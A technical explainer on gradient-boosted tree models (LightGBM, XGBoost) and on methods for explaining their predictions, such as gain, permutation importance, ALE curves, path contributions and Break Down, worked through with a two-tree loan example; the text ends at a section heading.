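# Explaining tabular and gradient-boosted models: methods and evidence

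## Gradient-boosted trees and what it means to explain them

Gradient-boosted decision trees are machine-learning models that predict an outcome from a row of a table, such as whether a borrower will default, a card payment is fraudulent, or a patient will return to hospital. Each model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, often hundreds or thousands, with each tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Most developers build them with one of three open-source libraries, XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM. The models are accurate, need little computing power to run, and are used for many decisions in credit, fraud detection and medicine. But no one can follow a sum of a thousand trees by eye, and people who are responsible for a decision or affected by it often want to know the reasons for it. Researchers have devised many methods for explaining the models' predictions, and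 these methods sometimes give different explanations.

### From a table to a boosted model

In tabular data, each row is one case, such as a loan applicant. Each column is a feature, such as income or the number of missed payments, except for the target column, which holds the outcome to predict. The columns hold different types of data, such as amounts in euros, postcodes, and yes/no answers, and their order has no meaning, unlike the order of pixels in a photograph.

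A decision tree sorts rows by yes-or-no questions about single features. The training algorithm starts with all the rows in one node, tries every feature and every threshold, and splits the rows in two with the question that most reduces the prediction error. It repeats this within each part until it meets a stopping rule. Each end node, or leaf, holds one number, which in the simplest case is the average target of the training rows in that leaf. A node's cover is the number of training rows that reach it.

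Boosting builds a model out of such trees one at a time. Suppose a lender has records of 100 past loans, of which 20 went unpaid, and codes an unpaid loan as 1 and a repaid one as 0. The model begins by predicting the average, 0.2, for everybody. That leaves an error of 0.8 on each unpaid loan and −0.2 on each repaid one. The algorithm now fits a small tree to these errors instead of to the outcomes. If one leaf gathers only unpaid loans, its value is 0.8. The algorithm does not add all of that. It first multiplies the tree's output by a small number called the learning rate, say 0.1, so the prediction for those loans rises from 0.2 to 0.28. The error is then 0.72, and the next tree is fitted to that. If every later tree picked out the same group, the prediction would reach 0.35 after two rounds and 0.72 after ten. In symbols, with *h*ₘ for the tree fitted in round *m* and ν for the learning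 rate:

*F*ₘ(*x*) = *F*ₘ₋₁(*x*) + ν · *h*ₘ(*x*)

The shrinking looks wasteful, but a single tree fits noise as readily as signal, and small steps leave later trees room to correct it.

When a model minimises squared error, each new tree can be fitted to the plain errors. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) gave the general form, in which each tree is fitted to the negative gradient, the direction that would reduce the chosen loss fastest for each row. This is where gradient boosting gets its name. For a yes-or-no outcome under the usual loss, that direction is the outcome minus the currently predicted probability. The trees' outputs add up to a raw score, which can be any number, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns it into a probability. For example, a raw score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a raw score of 1.2 becomes 0.77. The outputs add up exactly only on the raw scale,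 so most explanation methods for trees also work on that scale.

### What LightGBM adds

Finding the best question at each node is the slowest part of training. The simple approach sorts the rows by every feature and checks each possible threshold. LightGBM, which Microsoft released in 2016, first groups the values of each numerical feature into bins, so that incomes of 21,300 and 21,450 may count as the same value. At each node it totals the errors in each bin and checks only the boundaries between bins, which are far fewer than the rows. It also saves half the counting by computing totals for only the smaller of a node's two children and subtracting them from the node's totals to get the other child's.

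The manual for Microsoft's *LightGBM* (2026) includes a 2020 speed test on a physics dataset of 10.5 million rows. Training 500 trees took 3,794 seconds for XGBoost with exact thresholds, 166 seconds for XGBoost with its own binning, and 130 seconds for LightGBM. Binning thus accounts for most of the speedup, and it did not reduce accuracy in that test.

LightGBM also differs in the order in which it grows a tree. Most algorithms grow level by level, splitting every node at one depth before they go deeper. LightGBM splits the leaf whose split would reduce the loss most, at any depth, which produces lopsided trees. A tree with 31 leaves, LightGBM's default limit, is about five questions deep if it grows level by level, but in the extreme case leaf-by-leaf growth can put 30 questions on one path. For a given number of leaves, leaf-by-leaf growth usually fits the training data better. It can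 also overfit when there are few rows, which is why LightGBM offers a cap on depth and by default requires about 20 rows in every leaf. LightGBM's *Parameters Tuning* guide treats the number of leaves as the main control on a tree's complexity.

Long paths and categorical splits can both make a tree model harder to explain. A leaf at the end of a long path gets its value from a combination of many features, so that value can't be attributed to any one of them. For categorical features, LightGBM splits the categories into two sets, and a feature with 20 categories can be split in 524,287 ways. LightGBM finds a good split quickly by ranking the categories on their accumulated errors, but the result may be a test of whether an applicant's occupation is one of nine particular occupations.

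### Where boosted trees stand in late 2026

For many years boosted trees were the default choice for tables, but pretrained tabular models, also called tabular foundation models, have replaced them at the top of the public rankings. Each is a large neural network trained on many tables, most of them synthetic. The user gives it the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to predict, and it returns predictions without further training.

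*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report on the team's own pretrained model, reproduces the October 2026 standings on two public benchmarks. Both use Elo ratings, a system from chess based on head-to-head wins. The benchmarks set their zero points differently, so scores can be compared only within the same benchmark.

| Model | TabArena (51 datasets) | BeyondArena (98 classification datasets) |
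|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | 1,405 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1,859 | 1,377 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,410 | 1,143 |
| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,359 | 1,109 |
| Reference model, set at 1,000 | default random forest | default XGBoost |

LightGBM scored 1,410 on TabArena, ranking 25th of 99 entries. That standing depends a good deal on tuning. On the BeyondArena classification datasets, LightGBM scored 980 with default settings, 1,113 after tuning, and 1,143 when several tuned versions were combined.

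Trees still do well in some cases that the average hides. Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, who built the BeyondArena benchmark, found in *Beyond IID* (June 2026) that tuned trees and tuned conventional neural networks still led on tables of more than 100,000 rows. They also led on grouped data, where a model must make predictions for, say, a hospital absent from its training data. In May, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) had reported that its model beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours on tables of up to a million rows. Purucker and colleagues ran the same model on their 22 largest datasets and found it far behind. Their result deserves more weight because several of them work at Prior Labs, so they had no motive to reach it. Neither test covered the newest pretrained models, which have since moved ahead on BeyondArena as a whole.

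The gap is narrow in credit. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter. TabPFN-3 scored 0.764, and CatBoost, the best of the boosted trees, scored 0.750. The difference was largest on small samples. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while CatBoost tended to overestimate it. That hardly matters for ranking applicants, but a bank that sets aside capital against expected losses would have to correct it.

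Speed is the other reason trees persist. In *Pocket Foundation Models*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) start from a fraud scorer that must answer in under two milliseconds, when the fastest pretrained model they tried took 151 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Their remedy is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. They had the pretrained model label the training rows and then fitted XGBoost to those labels. Each row had to be labeled in a run without access to its true answer, because a pretrained model given the answer simply repeats it. Over 153 datasets, the distilled XGBoost reached an average AUC of 0.882 in 1.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The pretrained model reached 0.908, and CatBoost, without tuning for each dataset, reached 0.876. The gain over plain boosting is small, and on one table with 1,558 features the distilled model did clearly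 worse than CatBoost (0.950 against 0.978). A lender or payment firm that took this route would still be running boosted trees, and any explanation of its decisions would describe the XGBoost copy, not the pretrained model.

### Why a person can read one tree and not a thousand

A single small tree fits on a page, and a reader can understand it directly. To see why it gave an applicant a certain score, the reader follows the applicant's path from the top and notes the answer at each split, which gives a rule such as "missed payments and low income, therefore 1.0".

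By default, a LightGBM model has 100 trees of up to 31 leaves, and the one in Microsoft's speed test had 500 trees of up to 255 leaves. Every prediction is the sum of one number from each tree. Reading the trees one by one does not help much, because each tree after the first is fitted to the errors of the trees before it. The fifty-seventh tree may lower the score for low incomes only because earlier trees raised it too far. Merging the trees into one does not help either, because the result could be far too large to read. A model with 100 trees of 30 splits each has 3,000 splits. If those are spread evenly over 20 numerical features and no threshold repeats, they divide the space of possible applicants into roughly 10^43 boxes, each of which could have its own score. Friedman called boosted trees "interpretable" in a 2001 abstract, but the same abstract introduced special tools for interpreting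 them, so understanding these models has required extra computation from the start.

### A worked example

A model with only two trees is enough to show where the difficulties begin. In this example, with trees set by hand to keep the numbers round, a lender scores 100 loan applicants. Of these, 40 have missed payments in the past and 50 have a low income. The two features are independent, so 20 applicants have both. Tree A splits first on missed payments and then, for applicants who have them, on income. It gives 1.0 to applicants with both features and 0 to everyone else. Tree B splits only on income and gives +0.2 for a low income and −0.2 for a high one. The model adds the two outputs to get a raw score, where higher means riskier, and the lender declines any application that scores above 0.5.

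| Applicants | Number | Tree A | Tree B | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, low income | 20 | 1.0 | +0.2 | 1.2 | decline |
| Missed payments, high income | 20 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | accept |
| No missed payments, low income | 30 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.2 | accept |
| No missed payments, high income | 30 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | accept |

The average score over all 100 is 0.2. The applicant whose result we want to explain has missed payments and a low income, scores 1.2, and is refused.

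One common form of explanation is a feature attribution, a number for each feature measuring how much it contributed to the prediction. Contributions are measured from a baseline, usually the model's average output. Here the baseline is 0.2, and the model's output for the applicant is 1.0 higher. An attribution is additive if its numbers sum to exactly that difference. Many different splits between missed payments and income meet this requirement, such as 0.5 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, or 1.4 and −0.4. Every additive method is a rule for choosing one of these splits. The best known, the Shapley value, averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be revealed.

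The choice is hard because the effect of each feature depends on the other. Relative to the score of an applicant with neither, missed payments alone add nothing, a low income alone adds 0.4, and both together add 1.4. The extra 1.0 is an interaction, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. (It equals the applicant's distance from the average only by coincidence.) Nothing about the model determines how to divide that 1.0 between the two features.

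### Kinds of explanation, and two ways to judge them

A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as why this applicant scored 1.2. A global explanation concerns the whole model, such as which features it relies on most across all 100 applicants. The answers can differ because, in the example, income changes every applicant's score, while missed payments matter only for applicants with low incomes.

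A post-hoc explanation is one computed for an already trained model. An intrinsically interpretable model, such as tree A alone or a short points table, does not need one because a person can read the model itself as the explanation. Baesens and colleagues describe boosted trees, "often paired with a post-hoc XAI approach", as the standard way to build accurate credit scorecards (XAI stands for explainable AI). Whether lenders give up accuracy by choosing a readable model instead is a separate, empirical question.

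Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. The refused applicant's case shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. "We declined you because of your missed payments" would satisfy most loan officers, and probably the applicant as well. Yet in this model an applicant with missed payments and a high income scores −0.2, the same as one with a high income and a spotless record. The explanation leaves out income, on which the refusal also depends. An explanation can also be faithful to a bad model. If tree A had learned its rule from faulty records, a faithful explanation of the refusal would repeat the error, and a reader could not detect it from the explanation alone.

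## Measuring which features a model relies on overall

A global importance measure gives each feature one number for the whole model. Analysts use these numbers to drop features that add nothing, to catch features that should not matter but do, and to tell a manager or regulator what drives the scores. The common measures often rank features differently because some measure how much the trees used a feature in training, some how much the model's accuracy depends on it, and some how far the output moves when its value changes.

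### What the trees used: split count and gain

LightGBM has two built-in importance measures. The default, split count, is the number of times the trees split on a feature. It is crude because a split at the top of a tree, which sorts every row, counts the same as one near the bottom that sorts only 55. In the two-tree loan model, income has a count of 2 and missed payments a count of 1.

Total gain weights each split by how much it reduced the training loss. For squared error, let *S* be the sum of the targets in a node of *n* rows, and let the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the node's two children. Then:

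gain = *S*₁²/*n*₁ + *S*₂²/*n*₂ − *S*²/*n*

A feature's importance is the sum of the gains from all its splits. For losses other than squared error, the libraries replace the row counts in the gain formula with sums of the loss's second derivative.

If tree A's training targets equal its outputs, they are 1 for the 20 applicants with missed payments and a low income, and 0 for the other 80. At the root, *S* is 20 and *n* is 100, so *S*²/*n* is 4. The split on missed payments puts all 20 ones into a node of 40 applicants, where *S*²/*n* is 20²/40 = 10. The other child contributes 0, so missed payments gets a gain of 10 − 4 = 6. The split on income then puts the 20 ones in their own node, where *S*²/*n* is 20, so income gets a gain of 20 − 10 = 10.

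If tree A instead splits on income first and missed payments second, every applicant gets the same output, but income's gain becomes 20²/50 − 4 = 4 and the gain for missed payments becomes 20 − 8 = 12. The gains add up to 16 in either order, which is all the squared error there was to remove. Neither feature identifies the bad cases well without the other, so most of the reduction comes with whichever split is second. Tree B adds a gain of 4 to income. For the whole model, income therefore leads by 14 to 6 with the original tree A, and missed payments leads by 12 to 8 with the reversed one.

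A training run on these rows would choose the original order, because 6 is more than 4. A run that considers only a random subset of columns at each node, as is common, might not. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, give a more troubling case. They start with a small tree that predicts a high score only for patients with both fever and a cough, then change it so that a cough also raises the score by itself. Cough now matters more to the model, yet its gain and split count both fall.

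Correlated features add to the instability. If two columns carry nearly the same information, early trees that split on one leave little error for the other to reduce. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how importance becomes concentrated in an arbitrary few features in each correlated group, usually those used in the early splits. Two models trained on the same data with different settings can therefore have similar accuracy but rank the features quite differently. The paper measures importance by mean absolute SHAP, the average size of a feature's Shapley values, so the problem is not limited to gain.

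### The bias towards features with many values

Gain also equals (*n*₁*n*₂/*n*)·(*m*₁ − *m*₂)², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average targets in the two children. It is therefore never negative, and even a split on a column of random numbers has a positive gain because the two averages differ slightly. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2023) prove in *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* that the same holds for boosted trees under other losses.

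The number of possible splits makes this worse. A yes/no column offers one split, while a column of amounts can offer hundreds, and the training algorithm keeps the best one it finds. The best of several hundred useless splits can easily look better than a single split that is weak but real. Zhang and colleagues generated data in which the target was 0.1 times a yes/no feature plus noise ten times as large. Two other features, one with six categories and one continuous, had nothing to do with the target, but both got more gain in the boosted model than the real feature. The trees do split on such noise. On a chemistry dataset, LightGBM's AUC on test rows rose from 0.779 to 0.787 when they deleted a column with 224 categories.

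Most proposed corrections measure the gain on rows not used in training. Zhang and colleagues keep the sums *S* from the training rows but multiply them by averages *m*′ from held-out rows, which gives *S*₁·*m*′₁ + *S*₂·*m*′₂ − *S*·*m*′. If the feature is noise, the three held-out averages have the same expected value, so the expected gain is zero because *S*₁ + *S*₂ = *S*. They tested the corrected gain on 14 datasets with more than 30 features each by training new models on only the top-ranked 10, 20 or 30 percent of features. On average, these models did better than models trained on the top features from ordinary gain, permutation importance or SHAP.

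Sun (2022), in *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees*, also uses held-out rows but disputes the aim of giving noise features an expected score of zero. Sun's correction tends to give useless features negative scores, which separates them more clearly from useful ones. The correction was the best at distinguishing the two in three of four simulated tasks.

Both sets of tests concern feature selection, which differs from explaining an existing model. If a lender's model has learned to split on a meaningless account number, ordinary gain will show this, but corrected gain may put the account number near zero, so an auditor would want to see both figures.

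### What the accuracy depends on: permutation importance

Permutation importance depends only on the model's predictions, not on the structure of its trees. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average many trees grown independently on random samples of the rows. The analyst measures the model's loss on a set of rows, shuffles one column so that each row gets some other row's value, and measures the loss again. With *L* for the loss on one row and *x*′ᵢ for row *i* after the shuffle, the importance of the column is:

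(1/*N*) Σᵢ *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*′ᵢ)) − (1/*N*) Σᵢ *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ))

Suppose the true outcomes in the loan example equal the model's scores, so the loss before shuffling is 0. Shuffling missed payments changes the entry for 48 of the 100 applicants on average. Half of these applicants have a low income, and their scores change by 1.0. The other scores stay the same, so the average squared error rises to 0.24. The same calculation for income gives 0.44.

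| Measure | Missed payments | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Split count | 1 | 2 |
| Total gain | 6 | 14 |
| Total gain, tree A reversed | 12 | 8 |
| Permutation importance, either order | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Permutation importance is the same for both versions of tree A because they compute the same function. It is better to measure it on held-out rows, because a noise column that the model has memorised looks important on training rows.

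### Rows that could not occur

In the loan example the two features are independent, so every shuffled row could be a real applicant. Features in real data are seldom independent. If an analyst shuffles age but not years of employment, the table will soon contain a 19-year-old who has worked for 30 years. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column means the model is tested on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

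The model still scores such a row, but nothing in its training constrains the score. Hooker and Mentch generated two features with a correlation of 0.9 and a target that depended only on the first. A random forest trained on 200 rows was roughly right where there was data. Elsewhere its predictions also varied with the irrelevant feature, so shuffling that feature changed the predictions and made it look important. In a larger simulation with ten features and known coefficients, forests and neural networks ranked two correlated features above three others with the same coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient. A linear regression ranked the features correctly.

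The size of the error in these scores depends on the model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted several models to a dataset of Boston house prices. In a linear regression with interaction terms, one zoning variable had a permutation importance of about 220, which fell to 0.72 when they allowed only plausible shuffled values. The random forest's scores changed much less. A forest averages prices from its training data, so it can't predict a price outside their range. A boosted model sums its leaf values, so its predictions are also bounded, but less tightly.

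Conditional permutation is one remedy. Borgonovo and colleagues predict the feature from all the others, shuffle only the errors of that prediction, and add them back. A row's new value is then one that fits the rest of the row. (They do this on a transformed scale, which keeps the values within the observed range.) The other remedy is to delete the column, train a new model *f*′ without it, and compare the losses:

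(1/*N*) Σᵢ *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*′(*x*ᵢ)) − (1/*N*) Σᵢ *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ))

This needs a training run for every feature, and it no longer describes only the model in use. (Remove-and-retrain tests, which check explanations on benchmarks, rely on a similar step.)

Both remedies lower the scores of correlated features. In the ten-feature simulation, raising the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.9 lowers their conditional importance from 0.167 to 0.033, although their coefficients stay the same. In the extreme case, two columns of a lender's table might hold the same record of missed payments, from two credit bureaus. Deleting either column and retraining would not reduce accuracy, so both would score 0, even if deleting both would make the model much less accurate. Hooker and Mentch therefore suggest removing correlated features together as well as individually.

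Researchers disagree about whether these low scores are correct. Borgonovo and colleagues treat 0.033 as the true value because it measures the information that no other column supplies. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider it an understatement as worrying as the impossible rows, since a feature with a large coefficient can rank below one with a small coefficient. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) treats the two kinds of sampling as answers to separate questions. Free shuffling describes how the model responds when someone changes a value, and conditional sampling describes effects within the data as they are. The paper recommends reporting both when features are strongly correlated. That seems right, so the choice depends on the use. A lender deciding whether to keep paying for a data source should look at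 conditional importance or retrain the model without that source. An auditor asking whether the model itself responds to income needs free shuffling, and should check how many of the shuffled rows are plausible.

Hooker and Mentch trained a forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low when they shuffled the column and retrained the forest, presumably because other columns, such as the season, carry much of the same information.

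### How the output moves: partial dependence and its alternatives

None of these scores has a direction. Nor does mean absolute SHAP, which, as Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) stress in *φ-Table*, gives only the size of a feature's effect. To see whether the score rises or falls with a feature, analysts plot curves. Friedman introduced partial dependence in the same 2001 paper as gradient boosting. It sets feature *j* to a value *v* in every row, leaves everything else alone, and averages the predictions:

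PD(*v*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ with feature *j* set to *v*)

In the loan model, the partial dependence on missed payments is 0 without them and 0.5 with them, but no applicant's score changes by 0.5. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve leaves out the averaging and plots *f*(*x*ᵢ with feature *j* set to *v*) for a single row *i*. The curve rises from 0.2 to 1.2 for low-income applicants, including the one the lender refused, and stays flat at −0.2 for high-income applicants. When the ICE curves for a feature have different shapes, the feature interacts with others, and the average curve hides the interaction.

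Both kinds of curve use the same impossible rows as free shuffling, because they give every row every value. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of them. The method cuts the feature's range into intervals with about equal numbers of rows. Within interval *k*, which runs from *z*ₖ₋₁ to *z*ₖ and holds *n*ₖ rows, it moves only those rows, first to the upper edge and then to the lower edge, and averages the difference in the prediction:

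*D*ₖ = (1/*n*ₖ) Σᵢ [*f*(*x*ᵢ with feature *j* set to *z*ₖ) − *f*(*x*ᵢ with feature *j* set to *z*ₖ₋₁)], over the rows *i* in interval *k*

ALE(*v*) is the sum of the *D*ₖ up to the interval that contains *v*, minus a constant that makes the curve average zero. Each row's value changes only slightly, so the row stays close to real data. Taking the difference between two predictions for the same person also holds their other features fixed. Averaging the predictions for people with low incomes would instead attribute to income the effects of whatever tends to accompany it, such as missed payments.

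Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compared partial dependence and ALE curves from XGBoost models trained on simulated data with the same curves drawn from the true function. With 1,250 rows and a correlation of 0.9 between two features, a well-tuned model's partial dependence curve for one of them had a mean squared error of 0.28, while its ALE curve had an error of 0.016. The likely reason is that partial dependence uses the model's predictions for impossible combinations of feature values, where the model saw no data. Both errors were small for a feature unrelated to the others, which supports this explanation.

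ALE needs more rows, however, because it estimates the effect in each interval from only the rows in that interval. When Heiß and colleagues trained on 80 percent of the 1,250 rows and drew the ALE curve from the 250 held out, the curve's error rose from 0.016 to 0.047. With 100 grid points, each interval had only two or three rows. Unlike permutation importance, the curves were not noticeably less accurate when drawn on training rows, even when the model overfitted, so analysts can use all their data.

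## Path contributions and greedy attribution

Importance scores and averaged curves describe a model over many rows. The refused applicant wants to know why their own score is 1.2 when the average is 0.2. A simple method is to take the features one at a time and credit each with the change it makes to the score. When features interact, the credit each one gets depends on the order. The common methods choose the order greedily, taking the feature with the largest immediate effect at each step.

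### Following the path through the trees

Path contributions take their order from the trees themselves. Each node has a value, the average output of the training rows that reach it. As a row moves down the tree, this value changes at every split, and the method credits the change to the feature that the node splits on. With *p*(*t*) for the value of node *t* and *t*′ for the child the row moves to, feature *j* gets this much from one tree:

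Σ [*p*(*t*′) − *p*(*t*)], over the nodes *t* on the path that split on *j*

The intermediate values cancel, so a tree's contributions sum to the leaf's value minus the root's value. For a boosted model, the method adds up each feature's contributions over all the trees. The calculation takes about as long as making the prediction.

In tree A, the root value is 0.2 because 20 of the 100 applicants get an output of 1.0. The 40 applicants with missed payments average 0.5, so missed payments gets 0.3 from the first split. The refused applicant then moves to the leaf with value 1.0, so income gets 0.5. In tree B, income alone moves the value from 0 to 0.2. In total, missed payments gets 0.3 and income gets 0.7.

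If tree A splits on income first, the low-income node averages 0.4. Tree A then gives 0.2 to income and 0.6 to missed payments, so the totals become 0.4 for income and 0.6 for missed payments. Every applicant's score stays the same, but the main reason for the refusal changes. When a rule requires both conditions, the feature that is split on last gets most of the credit.

Training determines the order by putting the split with the larger gain first. This grows a tree quickly, but it isn't based on which feature matters more to this applicant. A training run that considered different columns at the root could reverse the order, and a lender that reports the largest contribution would then give the applicant a different reason. A real model's totals combine hundreds of trees with different orders, but unevenly, because features with a high gain on their own come first in most trees.

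Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues (2013) developed an early version for random forests in *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method*. The method became popular after Ando Saabas's 2014 blog post, *Interpreting random forests*, and many papers call it the Saabas method. Saabas compared it with linear regression, where each feature has a fixed coefficient. In a tree, a feature's contribution depends on the other features, because they determine the path. Income gets 0.5 from tree A for the refused applicant but nothing for an applicant without missed payments, whose path ends before the question about income.

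Saabas's Python package TreeInterpreter computes these contributions for scikit-learn's forests, and ELI5, another Python library, does so for LightGBM. LightGBM's R package computes them with lgb.interpret, and the manual for version 4.7.0 (July 2026) lists lgb.interprete as a deprecated alias. The source code shows that the function starts at the row's leaf, climbs to the root, takes the differences between successive node values, and sums them by feature. It returns a list of contributions to the raw score, without the baseline. The same package can also return Shapley values, which average over all feature orders, so it can give two different explanations of the same prediction.

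### Path contributions and regularised boosting

Sun proves that a feature's gain in a tree equals the sum, over the training rows, of its path contribution times the error the tree was fitted to, divided by the learning rate. In tree A, only the 20 applicants with both features have a nonzero target, which is 1. Missed payments contributes 0.3 to each of their predictions and income contributes 0.5, which gives 20 × 0.3 = 6 and 20 × 0.5 = 10, the same gains as before. Gain and path contributions therefore depend on the order of splits in the same way.

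Sun also proves that the order does not distort the contributions in one case. If the features are independent, the true relationship is a sum of their separate effects, and training data is unlimited, each feature's path contributions converge to its own effect as the number of trees grows.

Regularisation also makes the value of an inner node ambiguous. By default, XGBoost shrinks leaf values with an L2 penalty, λ. A leaf with *n* rows outputs the sum of their errors divided by *n* + λ instead of *n*, times the learning rate. An inner node's value could then be either the average output of the leaves below it or the output it would have if it were itself a leaf. The two are equal without a penalty. XGBoost and the SHAP library use the average in their quick approximation of Shapley values.

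Sun's method, PreDecomp, uses the value each node would have as a leaf. In Sun's example, three training rows have targets 0, 1 and −1. One yes/no feature singles out the row with target 1 and another singles out the row with target −1, so a tree with one split can use either equally well. With λ = 1, the average of the leaf outputs is −1/18 if the tree splits on the first feature and 1/18 if it splits on the second. PreDecomp's root value is 0 in both cases, so the baseline doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice. The difference between the two definitions disappears as the number of rows grows. PreDecomp still credits features in the order of the splits, so it does not settle how to divide an interaction.

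In Sun's simulations, importance scores built from PreDecomp on held-out rows generally separated useful features from noise at least as well as scores built from Shapley values. The dependence on order seems to matter less for sorting features over a whole dataset than for explaining one refusal.

### Break Down: fixing features one at a time

Break Down, which Mateusz Staniak and Przemysław Biecek introduced in 2018, uses only the model's predictions. It starts from the average prediction, sets one feature to the applicant's value in every row, and averages again. The change is that feature's contribution. It then fixes another feature as well, and continues until the average equals the applicant's own score. If *v*(*J*) is the average prediction with the features in *J* fixed, the contribution of feature *i* after those in *J* is:

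*v*(*J* and *i*) − *v*(*J*)

In the loan example, giving all 100 applicants a low income raises the average score from 0.2 to 0.6, while giving them all missed payments raises it only to 0.5. Income moves the average more, so it goes first and gets a contribution of 0.4. Giving the applicants missed payments as well raises the average from 0.6 to 1.2, so missed payments gets 0.6. Both versions of tree A give this result, since they make the same predictions. The result may still confuse readers, because Break Down puts income first for its larger effect but gives it the smaller contribution.

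At each step, the original search tried every remaining feature to see which one moved the average prediction most. With 20 features, that takes 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 averages, and each average needs a prediction for every row. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, replaced this search in a new version called iBreakDown. It measures each feature's effect on the overall average once, sorts the features by effect size, and then fixes them in that order. This takes about 40 averages. However, a feature whose effect appears only after another is fixed will rank low, whereas the original search could move it up once the other feature was fixed.

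The paper's main example shows how much the order can matter. A random forest trained on *Titanic* passengers gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96.4 percent chance of survival. The table lists the contributions in percentage points under two orders.

| Order | Sex | Class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, class, age | −19 | −6.6 | +81.2 |
| Sex, age, class | −19 | +48 | +26.6 |

Travelling in second class lowers the forecast for the boy in one order and raises it strongly in the other. Gosiewska and Biecek explain that most second-class passengers were adults, while most children travelled in third class. Second class therefore lowers the forecast for a male passenger of unknown age but raises it for a small boy.

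They suggest two remedies. One is to draw many random orders and show the range of each feature's contributions. A wide range suggests that the model is not additive. In the loan example, missed payments contributes either 0.3 or 0.6 depending on the order, which a single bar would not show.

The other remedy is to report interactions. iBreakDown fixes every pair of features together and subtracts their separate effects:

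interaction of *i* and *j* = *v*(*i* and *j*) − *v*(*i*) − *v*(*j*) + *v*(none)

The method ranks these interactions and the single-feature effects together by size. If a pair ranks above both of its features, the two features get one joint contribution. For the boy on the *Titanic*, age and class together get +53.5. All the contributions must sum to 55.6, so this leaves about +2 for sex, which had −19 when it came first. With 20 features there are 190 pairs to search, and this extra computation cancels out what the faster ordering saves.

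In the loan example, the interaction measured against the average is 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3. (The earlier figure of 1.0 was measured against an applicant with neither feature.) Income alone has an effect of 0.4, so iBreakDown places it first and can then no longer use the pair. It would therefore attribute 0.4 to income and 0.6 to the other feature and report no interaction, although the refusal depends on one.

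To measure how often interactions occur, Gosiewska and Biecek trained four models on each of 28 datasets and explained 50 rows per model, for a total of 5,600 explanations. They report that about 71 percent contained at least one interaction, but the counts in their tables give 2,036, or 36 percent. By those counts, the share was 51 percent for random forests, 46 percent for boosted trees of depth three, and 33 percent for boosted trees of depth two.

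It was also 15 percent for boosted trees with only one split each, which can't contain interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute this to correlations in the data, but that can't be the reason if the method works as they describe it. In an additive model, setting a column to one value in every row moves the average prediction by the same amount regardless of the values in the other columns. A more likely cause is that they explained probabilities instead of raw scores. The logistic function is curved, so features that add up on the raw scale appear to interact on the probability scale.

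### Ranking by the squared prediction gap

Break Down starts with nothing known about the applicant and fixes features one by one. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, start from the applicant's full row and disturb features instead. If changing a feature at random moves the prediction a long way, the prediction depends on it. For a row *x* and a set of features *S*, let *x*′ be a copy of the row in which the features in *S* have changed at random, each independently of the others. The prediction gap is the average size of the resulting change:

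PG(*x*, *S*) = E |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)|

A plain average without the absolute value would not work, because rises and falls could cancel out. Squaring the change also prevents this:

PG²(*x*, *S*) = E (*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*))²

To score a whole ranking of *d* features, the averaged form disturbs the top feature, then the top two, and so on, and takes the mean. With *S*ₖ for the top *k* features:

PGI²(*x*) = (1/*d*) Σₖ PG²(*x*, *S*ₖ), for *k* from 1 to *d*

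A ranking scores well if it puts the features with the largest effects first. OpenXAI, an open-source benchmark of explanation methods, uses the same average with the absolute gap.

For the refused applicant, suppose the random change replaces a feature's value with one drawn from the population. Redrawing income gives a high income half the time, and the score then falls from 1.2 to −0.2. The squared gap is 1.4² = 1.96, which averages to 0.98 over all draws. Redrawing missed payments removes them 60 percent of the time, and the score then falls by 1.0, so the average is 0.60. Redrawing both gives 1.28. These numbers only rank the features. They are not an additive attribution, since 0.98 and 0.60 do not sum to 1.28, and they have no sign to show whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

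The greedy ranking starts with the feature that has the largest PG², then repeatedly adds the feature that gives the largest PG² together with those already chosen. Here it puts income first and scores (0.98 + 1.28)/2 = 1.13. The reverse ranking would score 0.94.

### Why squaring allows an exact answer

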